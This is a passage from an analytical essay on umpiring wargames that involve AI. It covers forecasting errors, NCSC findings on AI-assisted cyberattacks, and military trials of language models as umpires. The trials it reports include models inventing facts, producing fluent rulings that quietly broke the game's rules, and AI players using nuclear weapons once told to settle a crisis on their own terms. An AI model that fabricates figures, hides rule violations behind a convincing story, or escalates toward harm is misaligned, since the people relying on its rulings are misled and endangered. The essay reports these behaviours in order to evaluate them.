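| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |
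| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were higher than most people's. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences produced the estimate of 2054, which was about 28 years too late.

None of these people was umpiring a wargame, so their errors are only indirect evidence about umpires. But a game about AI would probably recruit its experts from the same groups, and the forecasters had some advantages over umpires, since they answered precise questions without a room of players waiting for a ruling. Their errors were also mostly in the same direction, so adding more experts would have done little to correct them.

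A debate could even have made the umpire's estimate worse. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". In a matrix game, many experts would have sided with Marcus, and the umpire would have lowered the odds of something that happened about a year later.

These errors do not justify raising every estimate. The forecasts covered a single period in which AI sped up, and one surprise can make hundreds of forecasts wrong at once. If progress slowed, the same experts might overestimate it, and an umpire who had learned to double their figures would make the error worse.

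Todd identifies a forecasting mistake that umpires could avoid. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%. An umpire who starts an AI at 4% and adds four points each move reaches 16% after three moves, while one who doubles the figure each move reaches 32%. Todd corrected this by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards, so experts can improve when they get prompt feedback, but umpires in a game about a future war don't get any.

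Forecasters underestimated what AI could do, but they were right about how quickly it would change output and employment. An umpire might therefore be more willing to rule that an AI can find a software flaw than that an army has reorganised itself around the AI by the next move. This is only a starting point, because armies at war may adopt new tools faster than companies do in peacetime.

### Plans that no umpire could have devised

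Umpires who expect too little of AI might improve with practice. Practice helps less when an AI's plan is cleverer than anything the umpire could think of, because the umpire may not recognise that it is clever.

Checking a plan is sometimes easier than inventing it. If Blue's AI finds a flaw in Red's software, a programmer can try the attack on a copy of that software. Similarly, a computer can check a proof that no mathematician would have found. But if the AI advises Blue to leave a port undefended because Red's commander will suspect a trap and stop outside it, nobody can test how that commander would react. The umpire can only judge whether the plan sounds right.

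Experienced umpires have good reason to reject odd plans from human officers. If only 5% of those plans would work, an umpire who rejects them all is right 95% of the time. But if 60% of an advanced AI's odd plans would work, the same umpire is wrong 60% of the time. The umpire can't easily tell which case applies, because a brilliant plan and a foolish one may look equally odd. Accepting whatever the AI proposes isn't a solution either, since it lets through bad plans that come with persuasive reasons.

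Even experts often disagree about proposals in their own field. Anthropic's TASTE test, which is separate from TasteVal, uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that human researchers would agree with the test's preferred choice 77% of the time. The test measures agreement with human judgement about the proposals, not whether they would have worked, so a model would lose marks for choosing a better proposal that the researchers had underrated.

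### Physical limits and old attacks

Umpires can still enforce physical limits without understanding the AI, because those limits hold however clever the plan is. A convoy that sails at 15 knots needs 20 hours to cover 300 nautical miles, whoever plans the route, and a fleet with 50 missiles can't fire 60.

The lattice attack is an extreme example. According to CIRG, even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 2^120. An umpire therefore doesn't need to follow the mathematics to refuse to let Red use the published attack. The limit on a convoy is more dependable, because a better algorithm could greatly reduce the number of operations an attack needs but couldn't make a ship's engines more powerful.

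Umpires can also rule on effects without knowing how the AI produced them, as they do in the games where one side gets faster orders. If Red has broken a code, the umpire can announce that Red reads Blue's messages for two days. To account for the AI's generality, the umpire should apply the same ruling to every Blue system that uses that code. This method fails when the AI does something whose effect nobody has thought to list.

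Evidence from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives some support for adjusting the old cyber tables rather than replacing them. On 24 November 2026 it published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining hacking software originally built to test defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. This made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were "new or novel".

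The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had made a similar point three weeks earlier (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). He blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find on a huge scale. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) adds that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want.

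If that is right, an umpire can keep the rows for stolen passwords and unpatched software and change how often attackers try. If Red makes five attempts a move, each with a 10% chance of getting in, at least one succeeds 41% of the time. If AI lets Red make 20 attempts, that rises to 88%.

The umpire also has to adjust the defender's numbers, or the game will overstate the effect of AI. Horne said that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, and that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. If faster repairs halve each attempt's chance of success to 5%, Red has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. These calculations assume the attempts are independent, but 20 attempts by one model may all fail for the same reason.

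A week after the November post, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, even though the test had no planted flaw.

The two posts are compatible, because the first describes attacks that organisations had reported and the second describes what leading models can do in a test. An umpire can use an adjusted table for criminals with cheap models, but the table is a poor guide to a government with the strongest model available, especially now that unreleased models have found new weaknesses in widely used cryptography. The test also falls short of a real attack, so an umpire cannot tell from it what such a government would achieve against a defended network.

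### Language models as umpires

Military schools have begun to use language models to help with rulings. In academic year 2026, a few seminars at the US Army War College tried them in Pacific Strategy, a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. *Back to the Basics in Wargaming*, published in the college's online journal War Room, describes the trial.

Each team gave a 30-minute briefing and handed in a written plan, usually five to ten pages long. The faculty umpires loaded both plans into a language model along with the scenario and course materials. The model looked for points where the plans collided, recommended an outcome and wrote a timeline of events. When the plans led to a major battle, the faculty decided who won and the model supplied the losses. After one assault, it reported the loss of about 70% of two Chinese amphibious brigades.

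The faculty considered the trial a success because students spent their time planning instead of learning rules. One instructor briefed the main results immediately, and the detailed report followed 30 to 60 minutes later. But the model sometimes invented facts, so instructors had to edit its reports. A government system kept freezing and losing information, and the seminars switched to commercial systems. War Room does not describe a comparison with seminars where people made the rulings unaided, so it is unclear from the trial how much time the model saved or whether its rulings were better.

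The loss figures need particular caution because the faculty had already decided how the battle ended, and the model produced numbers to fit that result. A student could easily mistake a figure of 70% for the output of a combat model.

In the first round of play, the umpires also let the model choose its own criteria for comparing plans. It compared how each plan balanced risk against decisiveness, combined different kinds of forces, and worked with allies. These criteria are reasonable for grading student papers, and War Room observes that they generally match the curriculum, but a plan can do well on all three and still fail against an enemy. Students had used language models to help write their plans, so the model may have favoured writing that resembled its own.

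Instructors also kept having to look up basic information, such as how much ammunition was on Guam or how far an aircraft carrier could travel in 72 hours (2,160 nautical miles at 30 knots). War Room recommends giving everyone an agreed list of such figures, which is a small results table. Language models work well with a list like this because somebody has already found the data.

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway tested how well language models follow a game's rules. Its *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes a three-phase experiment called Frontlines of Rasputitsa, held on 28 November 2025.

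| Phase | What the AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Played a complete wargame | A coherent story, but critical failures to follow procedure |
| People and AI, first run | Explained rules, interpreted players' intentions and helped with rulings | Good at teaching, weaker at carrying out the rules accurately |
| People and AI, second run | The same, with the rules in a structured format | Much better at following the rules, and clearer rulings |

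In the first phase, a player who saw only the story might not have noticed that the AI had broken the rules, which is a reason not to judge a ruling by how well it reads. The third phase suggests a practical remedy, but the centre gives no error rates, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The structured format helped the AI apply the rules, but people still had to supply the numbers in them, and an AI that applies an outdated kill probability correctly will still get the wrong answer.

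Running the model many times doesn't remove its bias. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb is on the scale. Suppose an attack's true chance of success is 30%, but a language model tends to predict success in half its runs. After 1,000 runs, the umpire will have an estimate of about 50%, with a margin of error of three points, even though the estimate is about 20 points too high.

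League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, recommend comparing different models and checking them against something outside them, such as history or a mathematical solution. Comparing models will reveal a bias only if they don't all share it. Checking against history can also mislead, because a model may repeat what happened instead of working out what would happen. In a set of Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation on the board. There is no history of war involving superhuman AI to repeat, so a model might draw on published scenarios or fiction instead.

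A game's setup can also determine its results. League and Dawson ran a nuclear crisis game between two AI players, which avoided war even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they can't tell whether such behaviour comes from the models or from the game.

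Experts can find faults like these more easily when the simulated actor has a record of past behaviour. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and other military representatives. It played consistently, but Russia specialists found it too measured, since it never made a direct nuclear threat or acted out of pride. This was partly because the designers' instructions penalised escalation. The specialists could compare ChatGPT's play with decades of Russian behaviour. Nobody could check a language model's rulings on a superintelligence this way, because there is no record of how one behaves.

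Language models are still useful where the information exists or somebody can calculate it. They could sort hundreds of orders, catch conflicts between plans and explain a ruling to a player who disputes it. They also make sensitivity runs easy. An umpire could have a model work out the next move with Blue's AI succeeding at none, two or all five of its actions, and see whether Red's best response changes. If the response stays the same, the umpire can choose any of the three and carry on. If it changes, the designers know which estimate to work on, though the model can't supply the right value.
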